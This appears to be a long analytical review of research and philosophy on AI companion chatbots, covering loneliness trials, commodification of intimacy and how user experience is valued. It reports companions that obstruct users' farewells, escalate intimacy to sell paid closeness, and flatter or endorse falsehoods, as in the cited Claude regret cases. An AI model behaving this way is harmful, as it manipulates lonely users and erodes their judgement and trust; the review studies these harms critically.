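*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use, and found no significant effect of either the voice or the topic on any of these measures.

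People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up worse off on all four measures. This is the trial's most widely quoted finding, but it is a correlation. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and a person having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more. Since everybody in the trial used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

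*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same trial, in which participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that emotional conversations raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 7.5 points. Both trials suggest that confiding in an AI makes people more willing to do it again, even when it has not made them less lonely. However, a stated preference for an AI does not show that people are giving up their friends.

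The largest trial so far is less reassuring. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that people rated the conversations as pleasant.

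| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Lasting effect on loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC Psychology | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a one-line journal | Chatbot no better than the journal |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | None detected |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | None detected |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier, less satisfied, more depressed |

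Differences in what the trials compared probably help explain why only the French one found harm. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues compared one kind of AI use with another, so their main comparisons would miss any slight harm common to all kinds. Duration can't explain the difference, because three of the four trials lasted four weeks.

Kirk and colleagues also compared their month-long users with people who had a single session. Those who had discussed emotional matters for a month were no worse off, which conflicts with the French result. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the French comparison is stronger.

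Sample size also matters. In their trial plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 people completing the trial would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues had around 330 people per topic and would almost certainly have missed an effect that small. The French result may therefore be real but small.

It's also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. According to the plan, the conversations could backfire by encouraging rumination, in which people go over their problems without resolving them, or by replacing time with others. Writing about one's worries in a diary for 28 days might also encourage rumination, and the trial had no diary group for comparison. The increase in dinners eaten alone fits the second explanation better, although people who feel low may also go out less.

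The type of chatbot may matter as much as the amount of use. The French participants mostly had access to general assistants, and few people in any of these trials used a companion app they had chosen themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that Therabot, a chatbot Dartmouth researchers developed to treat mental illness, reduced symptoms by a clinically significant amount over a trial of several weeks. Its users talked to it on an average of 24 days a month, so frequent emotional conversation with software is not always harmful.

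### A year of use

Two studies have followed people for about a year, but neither assigned anyone to use a chatbot. One, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveyed adults in four Western countries up to four times. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people took part and 979 of them answered every survey. The results suggest that lonely people who turn to chatbots may become lonelier. The researchers suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

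The other study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is the only one of this length on users of a major companion platform. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. Those with heavier use at the second survey reported lower wellbeing, after the researchers adjusted for their wellbeing at the first.

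Time spent with other people accounted for most of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing. Heavier users saw others less in person, and people who saw others less felt worse. Once Zhang and colleagues took this into account, the remaining link was no longer statistically significant. The whole effect was also small. The part explained by time with others was about −0.02 on a standardised scale, where 1 would mean that chatbot use and wellbeing rise and fall in step.

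This mediation analysis is weaker than the one in the farewell experiments, where the researchers at least controlled which reply people got. Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only at the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing. The companion may have taken the place of friends, or people who had already lost touch with their friends may have turned to the companion. Almost two thirds of the original participants didn't return for the second survey, and the heaviest or unhappiest users may have been more likely to drop out.

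## What is being sold, and is it wrong to sell it?

Some critics would object to a company charging for an AI companion even if the companion never begged users to stay and left them no lonelier than before. They object to commodification, which means treating something as a good to be bought and sold when it was not one before, or arguably should not be one. How convincing this objection is depends on what the company sells, which could be access to the companion, degrees of closeness, the user's attention or the user's disclosures.

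The simplest thing AI companion companies sell is access to the companion. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) gives the example of CarynAI, a chatbot copy of the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie that cost $1 a minute. Companies that charge a monthly subscription also sell access, but less conspicuously.

Replika has also charged for greater closeness by reserving romantic and erotic conversation for paying subscribers. Companions can help create demand for this closeness. In the interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described companions that tried to intensify the relationship. One participant said the relationship turned romantic when the AI wrote an essay on a subject they had discussed.

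When an app shows advertisements, the advertiser is the customer and buys the user's attention. Disclosures are the least visible of the four things being sold. A company can sell what users confide or use it to personalise the companion, and users may not think of their confessions as something they give in exchange for the service. Someone could happily pay for a chatbot's companionship and still object to the company selling their confessions, so an argument against one kind of sale may not work against another.

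### From managed feelings to an intimacy economy

Companies sold feelings long before chatbots existed. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied flight attendants whose airline trained them to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as their guests. If a passenger was rude, they were supposed to imagine a sad reason for it so that they would feel real sympathy. Hochschild called this emotional labour, meaning managing one's own feelings for a wage. She worried that people who did it all day would lose track of which feelings were their own.

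A companion app sells similar warmth, but no worker has to produce it, so Hochschild's main complaint doesn't apply. People do work behind the scenes, such as the annotators who picked the more engaging replies for Meta, but they don't have to feel the warmth they judge. Bhat applies the term "emotional labour" to users, whose affection gives companies valuable data. This stretches the term, since users earn no wage and can usually stop when they like. The term does fit when users look after the companion, as one participant in the farewell experiments did by telling Jessie to take care of herself.

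The sociologist Eva Illouz's 2007 book *Cold Intimacies*, as Muldoon and Parke summarise it, traces how twentieth-century psychologists and self-help writers made emotional suffering into something experts could diagnose and measure. Companies could then sell remedies for it. Illouz calls the result emotional capitalism, in which feelings become part of economic life. Chatbots for lonely people continue a trade that already included self-help books and dating sites.

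In *Does Money Undermine Social Relations?*, Illouz (2012) also distinguishes commodification from what she calls economization, in which economic thinking changes a relationship that other norms used to govern. With Paradot's "relationship points," for example, even a user who never spends money on the app learns to treat closeness as a balance that goes up.

Bozdağ (2025), in *The AI-mediated intimacy economy*, argues that the attention economy is giving way to an intimacy economy, a market in which people exchange personal and emotional data for services fitted to their emotional needs. This describes the role of disclosures well, but not the source of revenue, which is mostly subscriptions and advertising. In effect, users barter disclosures for a companion that is better at pleasing them, which keeps them paying or watching advertisements.

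### Cruel companionship

Muldoon and Parke offer the most developed theory of how companion apps commodify intimacy. They start from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in the way of it, such as the American dream. They call a similar attachment to a chatbot "cruel companionship". The chatbot promises intimacy but cannot return it, while the user grows more dependent on the product.

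The theory relies on what Muldoon and Parke call the engagement-wellbeing paradox, in which a company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. Users want to feel better, but the company earns more from those who become dependent. Muldoon and Parke accept that these interests overlap as long as people value the service, but think they conflict once deeper attachment reduces wellbeing. "Paradox" seems the wrong word for an ordinary conflict of interest. A dating app loses two customers whenever it creates a lasting couple, and a physiotherapist loses a patient who recovers. The conflict gives companion companies a motive to keep people lonely, but doesn't show how many act on it.

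They describe three mechanisms. The first is emotional investment, in which the companion rewards people for confiding in it until they rely on it to manage their moods and find it hard to leave. The second is one-sided control, since only the user can suffer, and the developer can change the companion's personality or add new charges without asking. The third is displacement, in which easy company replaces more demanding human relationships and people stop practising the skills those relationships need.

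Muldoon and Parke offer a theory and measured none of this themselves. They support it with advertisements, other researchers' studies and cases from Muldoon's own book. The trials give it uneven support. One-sided control follows from how companies run the software, so it hardly needs a trial. Kirk and colleagues found signs of dependency, which give some support to the claim about emotional investment. The evidence for displacement is weaker. The French participants ate more dinners alone, but most of them used general assistants, and the year-long link among Character.AI users was tiny. Muldoon and Parke call cruel companionship a structural feature of the apps, although they grant that it doesn't affect every user. So far, the evidence fits a risk to some users better than an effect on all of them.

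Their political argument doesn't depend on these results. They think governments have let mental health services and community life decline, and that companies now sell individuals a private remedy for a collective problem. This could be true even if the remedy works. They reproduce Replika advertisements that they say target lonely men and people with childhood trauma. Arnet similarly complains that companions rely on loneliness to create demand. But medicine relies on illness in the same way, and we object only when the seller helps to keep people ill.

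*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) builds on the theory and argues that the conditions that make AI companionship possible also produce users' bad experiences, because intimacy always leaves people open to betrayal and loss. If that is right, better engineering can make a companion safer, but it can't remove the risk without also removing the intimacy.

### Gender and race as selling points

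Muldoon and Parke argue that companies also make gender and race part of the product. Many companions follow the pattern that Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy call the "smart wife", who is nurturing, always available and never starts an argument. Siri and Alexa had already led users to associate service software with a helpful female voice. Subscription tiers let people buy more intimacy from a partner who asks for nothing back. Muldoon and Parke fear that users will come to expect the same from women.

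They point out that Replika prominently displays a range of skin tones and hairstyles. They regard this as borrowing racial identities to sell software, since users get the appearance of racial difference without the responsibilities of a real interracial relationship. They also argue that Asian-looking companions repeat an old stereotype of Asian people as technically skilled, obedient and slightly inhuman.

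The evidence for these claims is mixed. Muldoon and Parke cite directly relevant studies in which personas labelled female behaved more submissively and personas labelled male expressed more anger. But one of their most striking figures, that only 1.4% of 222 virtual influencers presented as white, concerns a product they exclude from their definition of AI companions. A choice of skin tones is also not a stereotype in itself, and an app that offered only white characters would deserve criticism too. The case would be stronger if researchers changed only a companion's apparent race and found that it became more obedient.

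People don't always want docility, either. When Bhat searched Character.AI for "girlfriend", the popular results included a rude ex who secretly wants the user back and a strict partner with a short temper. The results for "boyfriend" included a murderer and a possessive, aggressive character. These characters don't fit the model of the docile "smart wife", though users can still rewrite or delete them.

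Holdier and Weirich argue in *AI Romance and Misogyny* that AI romance products sell users a partner, usually a feminised one, whom they can control without risk to themselves. By making such control seem normal, they say, the products communicate an unjust view of relationships and so subordinate real women. This argument is about harm to women, so it doesn't require the companion to have feelings, but it does depend on whether the message influences users outside the app. The month-long trials measured users' moods and loneliness, but not how they treated their human partners.

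### Does payment spoil the companionship?

Philosophers have argued for decades about which things money should not buy, mostly with kidneys, surrogacy and sex in mind. They have hardly begun to apply those arguments to AI companions. Most of the philosophical work on companions from 2025 and 2026 concerns other questions. *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), for instance, is about how companions affect people's sense of self. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, who published a book on friendship and chatbots in May 2026, mentions corporate control as one risk among several in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*. Testing the older arguments on companion apps therefore means extending them to a new case.

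Michael Sandel argues in a Boston Review essay that buying some goods corrupts them, either destroying or degrading them. A bought kidney works as well as a donated one, but a hired friend isn't a friend, because paying for the friendship destroys it. A wedding toast falls in between. A best man could buy one from a website for $149, and the guests might cry, but the toast would mean less to the couple if they found out he had bought it.

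A hired friend falls short because a friend should care about you for your own sake, and a hired one is there for the money. A chatbot has no such motive. The payment goes to the company, and the chatbot would be no more of a friend if it were free. Helton (2026) argues in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* that language models can neither care about people for their own sake nor receive that kind of care. If so, there is no friendship between user and chatbot for payment to undermine.

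Sandel also argues that payment can crowd out better motives. In 1993, economists asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste site there, and 51% said yes. When the economists added yearly payments to the proposal, support fell to 25%, and most of those who refused said they could not be bribed. The villagers had a sense of civic duty that money could displace. A chatbot has no such motive, so the argument doesn't apply to the companion, though it might still apply to the user.

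A closer comparison for a companion's "I missed you" is a bought wedding toast, except that there is no best man. Sandel is suspicious of the toast because its effect may depend on deceiving the couple. But a user who knows the companion is software is more like a couple who ordered the toast themselves and might enjoy it anyway.

The company would also face the much worse charge of slavery if there were someone on the other side of the conversation. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that anything capable of friendship must be capable of genuine care, and would therefore be a person or something close to one. Nomi advertises "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul", which the company would have no right to sell if the description were true.

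Elizabeth Anderson's version of the corruption argument holds up better because it concerns how people value things. According to a University at Buffalo teaching guide, she distinguishes several ways of valuing, including use, respect, friendly appreciation and loving commitment. *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (Anderson, 1990) proposes a theory of what makes economic goods different from others. According to *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course handout on her later work, she thinks markets suit goods that people can properly produce and enjoy under five norms. Under these norms, dealings are impersonal, self-interested and exclusive to the buyer. They also respond to what buyers want, whether or not it is good for them, and rely on "exit" over "voice", meaning that unhappy customers leave rather than argue.

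A companion app follows market norms, while its character imitates a relationship that doesn't. The company deals impersonally with millions of people, but the character tells each of them that they are special. A friend sometimes refuses to give people what they want, but a participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to agree with her. Attempts to leave often fail too. Another participant had decided to delete her app after an exam, and said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". The freedom to leave is supposed to protect customers in a market, so a companion that obstructs it fails as a fair commodity as well as a friend.

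Other writers worry less about the user than about how people in general understand love. Sanwoolu, in *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*, argues that if companions become common enough, people may start to judge human partners by how available and responsive they are. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), one of the few works with a section on the commodification of intimacy, uses the philosopher Alain Badiou's view that love is built from the difference between two people and depends on the risk of failure. A companion that is certain to love the user back offers neither difference nor risk. These may be good reasons to be wary of AI companions, but they would apply equally to a free one.

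### The user's self as merchandise

In *Contested Commodities* (1996), Margaret Jane Radin argued that some things, such as our bodies and relationships, are so much a part of who we are that treating them as interchangeable goods with a price damages our understanding of what a person is. The damage extends beyond the people who sell them. If everyone knew the market price of sex, couples who never paid for it might start to think of each other in terms of price.

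CarynAI sold an imitation of a living woman, but most companion apps do not sell a real person or an imitation of one. For those apps, Radin's argument has to be about the user rather than the seller. It applies quite well to users, because what they confide to a companion is much more personal than the subscription fee. Paradot, for example, charges users to read the companion's memories of them, in effect selling their own disclosures back to them.

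An example from Radin's earlier work on property suits companions even better. Insurance money makes up for a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller, but not for one stolen from the person who wore it. A companion starts out like the jeweller's ring, as one of millions of similar accounts. After two years of conversation, it is like the wearer's ring to the user, but it is still stock to the company. This is no argument against selling rings or access to companions, but it does suggest that ordinary commercial rules may be too weak once the user has grown attached.

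Radin's view also counts against one popular remedy. Bozdağ proposes that the law recognise emotional data as intellectual property, and suggests that blockchain technology could give people more control over it. This would strengthen users' legal position, but it would also let them sell the data, and a lonely person short of money might sell it cheaply. On Radin's view, the proposal could therefore increase the commodification it was supposed to limit. She often preferred incomplete commodification, in which people may buy and sell a thing, but under rules that protect its personal side.

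### Buyers in a weak position

Debra Satz, a political philosopher, pays more attention to who is trading than to what they trade. She calls some markets noxious, and *Satz’ Account of Noxious Markets* (2013) explains that neither the consent of both parties nor market efficiency is enough to make them acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on markets describes two of her reasons for limiting a market. One is vulnerability, when a desperate situation narrows a person's choices. The other is weak agency, when people are poorly informed or depend on decisions that others make. She also considers how much the market harms individuals and society.

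In the companion market, the weaker party is usually the buyer, whereas discussions of vulnerability often involve a desperate seller, such as a poor person selling a kidney. Satz's argument therefore applies even when the companion is not human, as long as the customer is lonely and the company knows a great deal about them.

Weak agency is common among users of AI companions, who can't see whether a company rewards the chatbot for keeping them talking and can't easily predict how attached they will become. Qizilbash (2018) makes a similar point from economics in *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*. He defends the view that people are better off when they get what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. On this view, markets can fail people whose actual preferences are neither informed nor rational, which gives the government a case for intervening.

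Markets may also shift people's wants towards things that companies can supply at a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the term "preference pollution" for this effect. The ChatGPT trial found a similar shift in people assigned to personal topics, who became more willing to discuss personal issues with an AI. We don't know whether they would endorse that change on reflection.

Vulnerability varies more, since many people on Character.AI are writing fiction for fun and would not worry Satz. The average effects in the trials also don't come close to the extreme harm she has in mind, although the worst cases may. Her argument therefore supports protecting certain buyers more than it supports closing the market. Satz also warns that a ban can create a black market. That seems likely here, because anyone with a good computer can run an openly available model at home, with no company accountable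 for what it does.

### The case for letting people buy it

In her review of Sandel's book, Illouz summarises the work of the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who argues that money and intimacy are compatible and routinely mix. Families share inheritances and pocket money as well as love, and the payments take on the meaning of the relationship. Zelizer found that life insurance, which puts a price on death, spread while people were coming to regard children's lives as sacred. Illouz complains that Sandel offers no way to distinguish relationships damaged by money from those in which money plays its normal part.

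Zelizer's point is a strong objection to the view that payment by itself ruins affection. A man who buys his AI companion a virtual necklace may sincerely mean it as a gift. But his money goes to a company outside the relationship, whereas pocket money passes between family members. The companion can't wear the necklace, sell it or give him something in return.

The same difficulty weakens the reply that paid companions can still care about their customers. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Satz argues against Sandel that a paid carer can still love the children she looks after. *Yes, Friendship and Love Can Be Bought and Sold* (2026) goes further, arguing that philosophers have idealised friendship, that people can choose to care for each other, and that payment need not determine how they value one another. Its four cases are virtual companionship, healthcare companions, Victorian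 lady's companions and companionship in sex work. But a person paid to chat online might come to like the customer, while a chatbot, on the usual view, cannot, so the care cannot be mutual. Replacing the person with a chatbot therefore removes some of the best defences of selling companionship, along with some of the objections to it.

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if people may give something away, they may also sell it. This defence would apply even if the companion doesn't care about the user. Critics often reply that selling certain things expresses disrespect, but Brennan and Jaworski think the meaning of a sale depends on convention, which we can change. People love dogs they bought, and collectors revere paintings they paid for. On this view, anyone who would allow a free companion should allow a paid one.

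Sparks (2017), in *Can't Buy Me Love*, answers that every purchase expresses at least a preference. Love and admiration are responses to qualities in a person, so nobody can buy them, only something similar. Someone who regularly buys the imitation when they could seek the real thing shows that they prefer it, and that may be the wrong attitude to love. Sparks limits this argument to cases where the bought good resembles the real one and interferes with it, and where the real one is available without too much hardship.

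An AI companion resembles a friend, but it gets in the way of friendship only if it uses up the time or the desire for it. Someone who talks to Replika on the bus and has dinner with friends isn't expressing much about friendship. Sparks's argument applies best to a person who could make friends and decides not to bother, and hardly at all to someone who is housebound or has tried for years and failed. Sparks replies that even when love isn't available, people can usually improve their chances of finding it, but admits that buying a companion then sends a much weaker message.

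Brennan and Jaworski reply in *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money* (2018) that people can buy such things without defective preferences, and that Sparks hasn't shown that acting on a defective preference is wrong. They also doubt that the way people give love away is better than a market. People give affection partly according to looks, health and luck, and those who get little of it may not find that system admirable.

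Users probably find therapy the most natural comparison. Sandel, in *Markets, Morals, and Civic Life*, grants that a hired friend might make a helpful therapist. Payment has advantages there, because clients can talk about themselves for an hour without having to listen in return. A companion offers that freedom at a fraction of the price. But a good therapist tries to help clients manage without therapy, and professional rules forbid romance with clients. According to the Pomona handout, Anderson worries that profit-making firms push professionals towards market norms, such as selling procedures that patients don't need. Companion apps have no professional norms to counter that commercial pressure.

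Novels are a better comparison for people who use companions as fiction. Readers pay to fall in love with characters who don't exist, and nobody thinks this corrupts love. Dickens sold his novels in instalments and used suspense to bring readers back for the next one. But a novel is the same for every reader and comes to an end. It can't add a line asking a particular reader to stay when they are about to put it down.

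The hardest case for critics is the user with no alternative. For someone alone and awake at night, the choice may be between a chatbot and nobody, and it doesn't help them to hear that a friend would be better. Munn and Weijers (2023) find no good reason in principle to oppose friendships between humans and AI, though they allow for practical worries if such friendships became widespread. In her reply to Sandel, Satz says there is a strong initial case for a market when it greatly increases the supply of something people need. Companies can supply more chatbots far more easily than a society can provide lonely people with friends.

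Yet people with no alternative are also the least able to refuse a bad deal. Radin called this a double bind, because banning a sale and allowing it can both hurt the people we want to protect. The lack of an alternative is a good reason to keep companions available, but it doesn't justify whatever terms companies set, just as a village's need for its only pharmacy doesn't justify the pharmacy's prices.

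### Objecting to the sale or to its terms

If a charity gave away the best companion on the market, with no advertisements and no use of people's data, anyone who still objected would be objecting to AI companions rather than to their sale. Helton would still object, because she thinks relationships that mimic friendship in a certain way are bad in themselves. Holdier and Weirich's complaint about control over a feminised partner would also mostly still apply.

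If a charity ran the companion, other objections would disappear, because there would be no locked romance, no sale of attention and no shareholders who gain when a lonely person stays lonely. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Money Can't Buy* criticises Sandel for treating all markets alike, when a sale by a nonprofit may be quite different from a sale by a for-profit company. Flourish, the public benefit corporation in the farewell audit, let users go all 200 times they said goodbye. A charity could still have a reason to keep users talking, since it might want impressive usage figures to show its donors.

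Selling access is the easiest of the four sales to defend. The user knows the price, and none of the general arguments shows that it is wrong to charge a well-informed adult for a chatbot's company.

Selling closeness is more doubtful. A game can reasonably charge for an extra chapter, and a romance tier that users choose from a menu is not very different. Selling closeness becomes objectionable when the companion creates the desire and then charges to satisfy it, because the app is then using the user's attachment against them. The Replika reviews about blurred photographs describe this practice.

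A companion product that sells its users' attention to advertisers lets a third party into a private conversation. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) calls the business "affection as a service". He doesn't oppose selling companionship, but he objects to undisclosed promotions inside affectionate conversations, because users think they are talking to a companion when they are also hearing from an advertiser. Paying users could face these promotions too, so a subscription doesn't guarantee that the user is the company's only customer.

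Disclosures are the hardest to sell fairly, because people confide in a companion on the understanding that they are confiding in someone. A company could ask permission before using each kind of disclosure, but most users would probably agree, because a companion that couldn't remember what they told it would be worse. A flat fee with no advertising and no outside use of the data would meet most of the objections to how companies sell companionship, though companies would still have a reason to stop people from cancelling.

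## What is the user's experience worth, and who decides?

Whether people get a fair deal from an AI companion depends partly on how good the experience is for them. Users can judge a conversation by what they value, companies by what users do, and philosophers by theories about what makes a life go well, and these judgments can differ.

### What users value and regret

Nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds in a US-UK survey had used chatbots for companionship, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). Yet under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. Most people who try a chatbot for company apparently don't become attached to it, but much of the detailed testimony comes from people who did.

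Many of them post on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. For *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues used a language model to classify the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025.

| What the post reported | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Clear net benefit to the user's life | 25.4% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
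| Emotional dependency | 9.5% |
| Losing touch with reality | 4.6% |
| Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
| Clear net harm | 3.0% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

In the forum posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, those describing a net benefit outnumber those describing a net harm by more than eight to one, but this ratio can't be applied to users in general. Members joined a forum that exists to support these relationships, and the sample contains only the posts they ranked highest. Someone who gave up a companion in disgust has little reason to post there. The researchers acknowledge this selection bias. They also report that 71% of posts described no negative effects, but a person sharing a picture of their AI boyfriend may not have mentioned any. The study used a language model to label the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of a second model.

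The forum is more useful for learning what people value. One member with borderline personality disorder, who constantly looks for signs of rejection and so finds people exhausting, wrote that talking to the companion gave them energy to spend on human friends. Another wrote that the companion "will never abuse me, cheat on me, or take my money". Both value safety, but the first uses that safety to get back to other people, while the second compares the companion favourably with them.

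About 10% of the posts described a relationship that developed unintentionally from practical use of a chatbot, and 6.5% described a deliberate search for a companion. The partner was ChatGPT in 36.7% of posts and Replika in 1.6%, so the forum provides little evidence about whether users of dedicated companion apps are happy with what they bought.

Reviews of the research cover more ground but rely on the same weak samples. *Potential and pitfalls of romantic Artificial Intelligence (AI) companions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws on 23 articles. The benefits it lists include emotional connection, personal growth, sexual connection, stress relief and the freedom to customise a partner. The pitfalls include over-reliance, manipulation by the chatbot, misuse of data, damage to human relationships and shame. Singapore Management University summarises a later review, which shares a co-author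 with the first and adds commercial persuasion and compulsive use to the risks. These lists establish that the effects occur, but not how often.

Most of the empirical studies in the review by Banks and Li recruited people who were easy to reach, such as members of online panels and existing user communities. Their samples ranged from 3 to 1,381 people, and 14 of the 45 studies didn't report whether participants had used a companion machine before. Banks and Li also searched specifically for relationships that people experienced as positive, because they consider this part of what companionship means. That definition is reasonable, but it means the review can't show how often these relationships go badly.

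App-store reviews include more unhappy customers. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of their five apps, written between April 2025 and April 2026. For each behaviour they studied, they retrieved the 20 most similar reviews and counted how many described it. This is a good way to check whether users notice a tactic, but it doesn't measure how many users mind, because no count could exceed 20.

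Regret is harder to find than complaints, because people may not tell anyone about it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant. In about 50 cases, users had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it, with some writing "It wasn't me." In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had supported, and many seemed to have acted on them. Most of these users expressed no regret, apparently because they still believed the falsehoods.

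These cases are very rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations, and Claude isn't a companion app. The method also misses anyone who felt regret but didn't mention it in the same conversation. Still, the second group is a reason not to treat a lack of regret as approval.

### What companies record

A company can't observe whether a user is glad to have had a conversation, so it relies on ratings, time spent and return visits. A thumbs up records how the user felt about a reply at that moment. Users may stay because they enjoy the conversation, but also out of politeness or curiosity, as when people in the farewell experiment stayed after the teaser without expecting to enjoy it more. People return to things they appreciate, but also out of habit or because they have nobody else to talk to.

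Users can give high ratings to conversations that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that conflicted with their values. In data from users who had sent feedback, the moderate and severe cases got thumbs up more often than the average conversation. This could mean users mistook flattery for help, but the researchers acknowledge that some people may simply want to hand over decisions.

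A subscription to Character.AI shows only that the paid features are worth the price to the few users who subscribe. Payment seems a more serious test because it costs the user something, but it doesn't show what the companion is worth to everyone else, who can already talk to it for free.

Economists also value free products by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give them up. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The participants became slightly happier, and afterwards wanted less money to give it up again. A user attached to an AI companion might demand a large sum to go a month without it, but we couldn't tell from the sum alone whether it reflected how good the companion was or how hard it was to leave.

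### One evening, three verdicts

A user may most want to keep talking to one companion, most enjoy talking to another, and later most endorse having talked to a third. Suppose a woman wants to talk about a quarrel with her sister. The table shows how the evening might go with three versions of the same companion. The numbers are invented, and the scores are out of ten.

| What the companion does | Minutes she stays | Enjoyment that night | How glad she is two weeks later |
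|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that it has noticed something about her sister, and keeps putting off saying what | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Tells her she is right and writes an angry message, which she sends | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Asks what she wants to happen, and suggests waiting until morning | 15 | 6 | 8 |

A company that measures time spent chatting would keep the companion that hints, while one that asks for a rating at the end of the chat would keep the companion that wrote the angry message. Only a company that waits two weeks to ask for the rating would choose the companion that told her to sleep on it. Counting return visits might not help, because the angry message could bring her back the next night to talk about the consequences.

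Her later judgement seems the best of the three because by then she knows what happened, but it can still mislead. If the angry message had produced an apology, she might have given that evening a nine. Memory also distorts how an experience felt. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water, once for 60 seconds and once for 90, with the water warming slightly in the last 30. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain. A companion could similarly improve people's memories of a dull evening with a warm goodbye.

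A company could reduce these problems by surveying many users more than once. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, recommends voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, along with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. It proposes using the answers first to evaluate models, and to train them only once researchers have validated the measures. That caution makes sense, because a companion trained to score well in follow-up surveys might learn to influence the answers. People who have quit the app are also the least likely to reply.

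### Pleasure, preferences and real relationships

Hedonists think an experience is good for a person to the extent that it feels good. They needn't approve of the companion that wrote the angry message, because the weeks of misery afterwards count too. But if a housebound man enjoys an hour with his companion every night and it causes no trouble later, a hedonist would say he is better off and nothing important is missing.

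Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to this view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as making a friend, by stimulating their brains while they floated in a tank. Once inside, they would think it was really happening. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he was right, people want more from love than the feeling of being loved.

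Some of that reluctance may come from a preference for the life one already has. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their life outside, nearly half chose to stay.

An AI companion is also much less deceptive than Nozick's machine. Its users know it is software, and they spend the rest of the day in the ordinary world. Some of what happens in the conversation is real, too, such as any insight the woman in the example gains into what she wants from her sister. Nozick's argument therefore counts most against the value of feeling loved by the companion, and very little against the value of an enjoyable or useful chat.

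Other philosophers think that what is good for people is getting what they want. On this view, the value of a companion depends on what the user wants from it. Someone who wants to talk at three in the morning can do that. But one member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI hoped for a romance and worried about forcing it on a companion who might not be willing. That person wanted a willing partner. On the usual view, a chatbot can't be willing or unwilling, so the desire would go unmet even if the companion said yes and the user was delighted.

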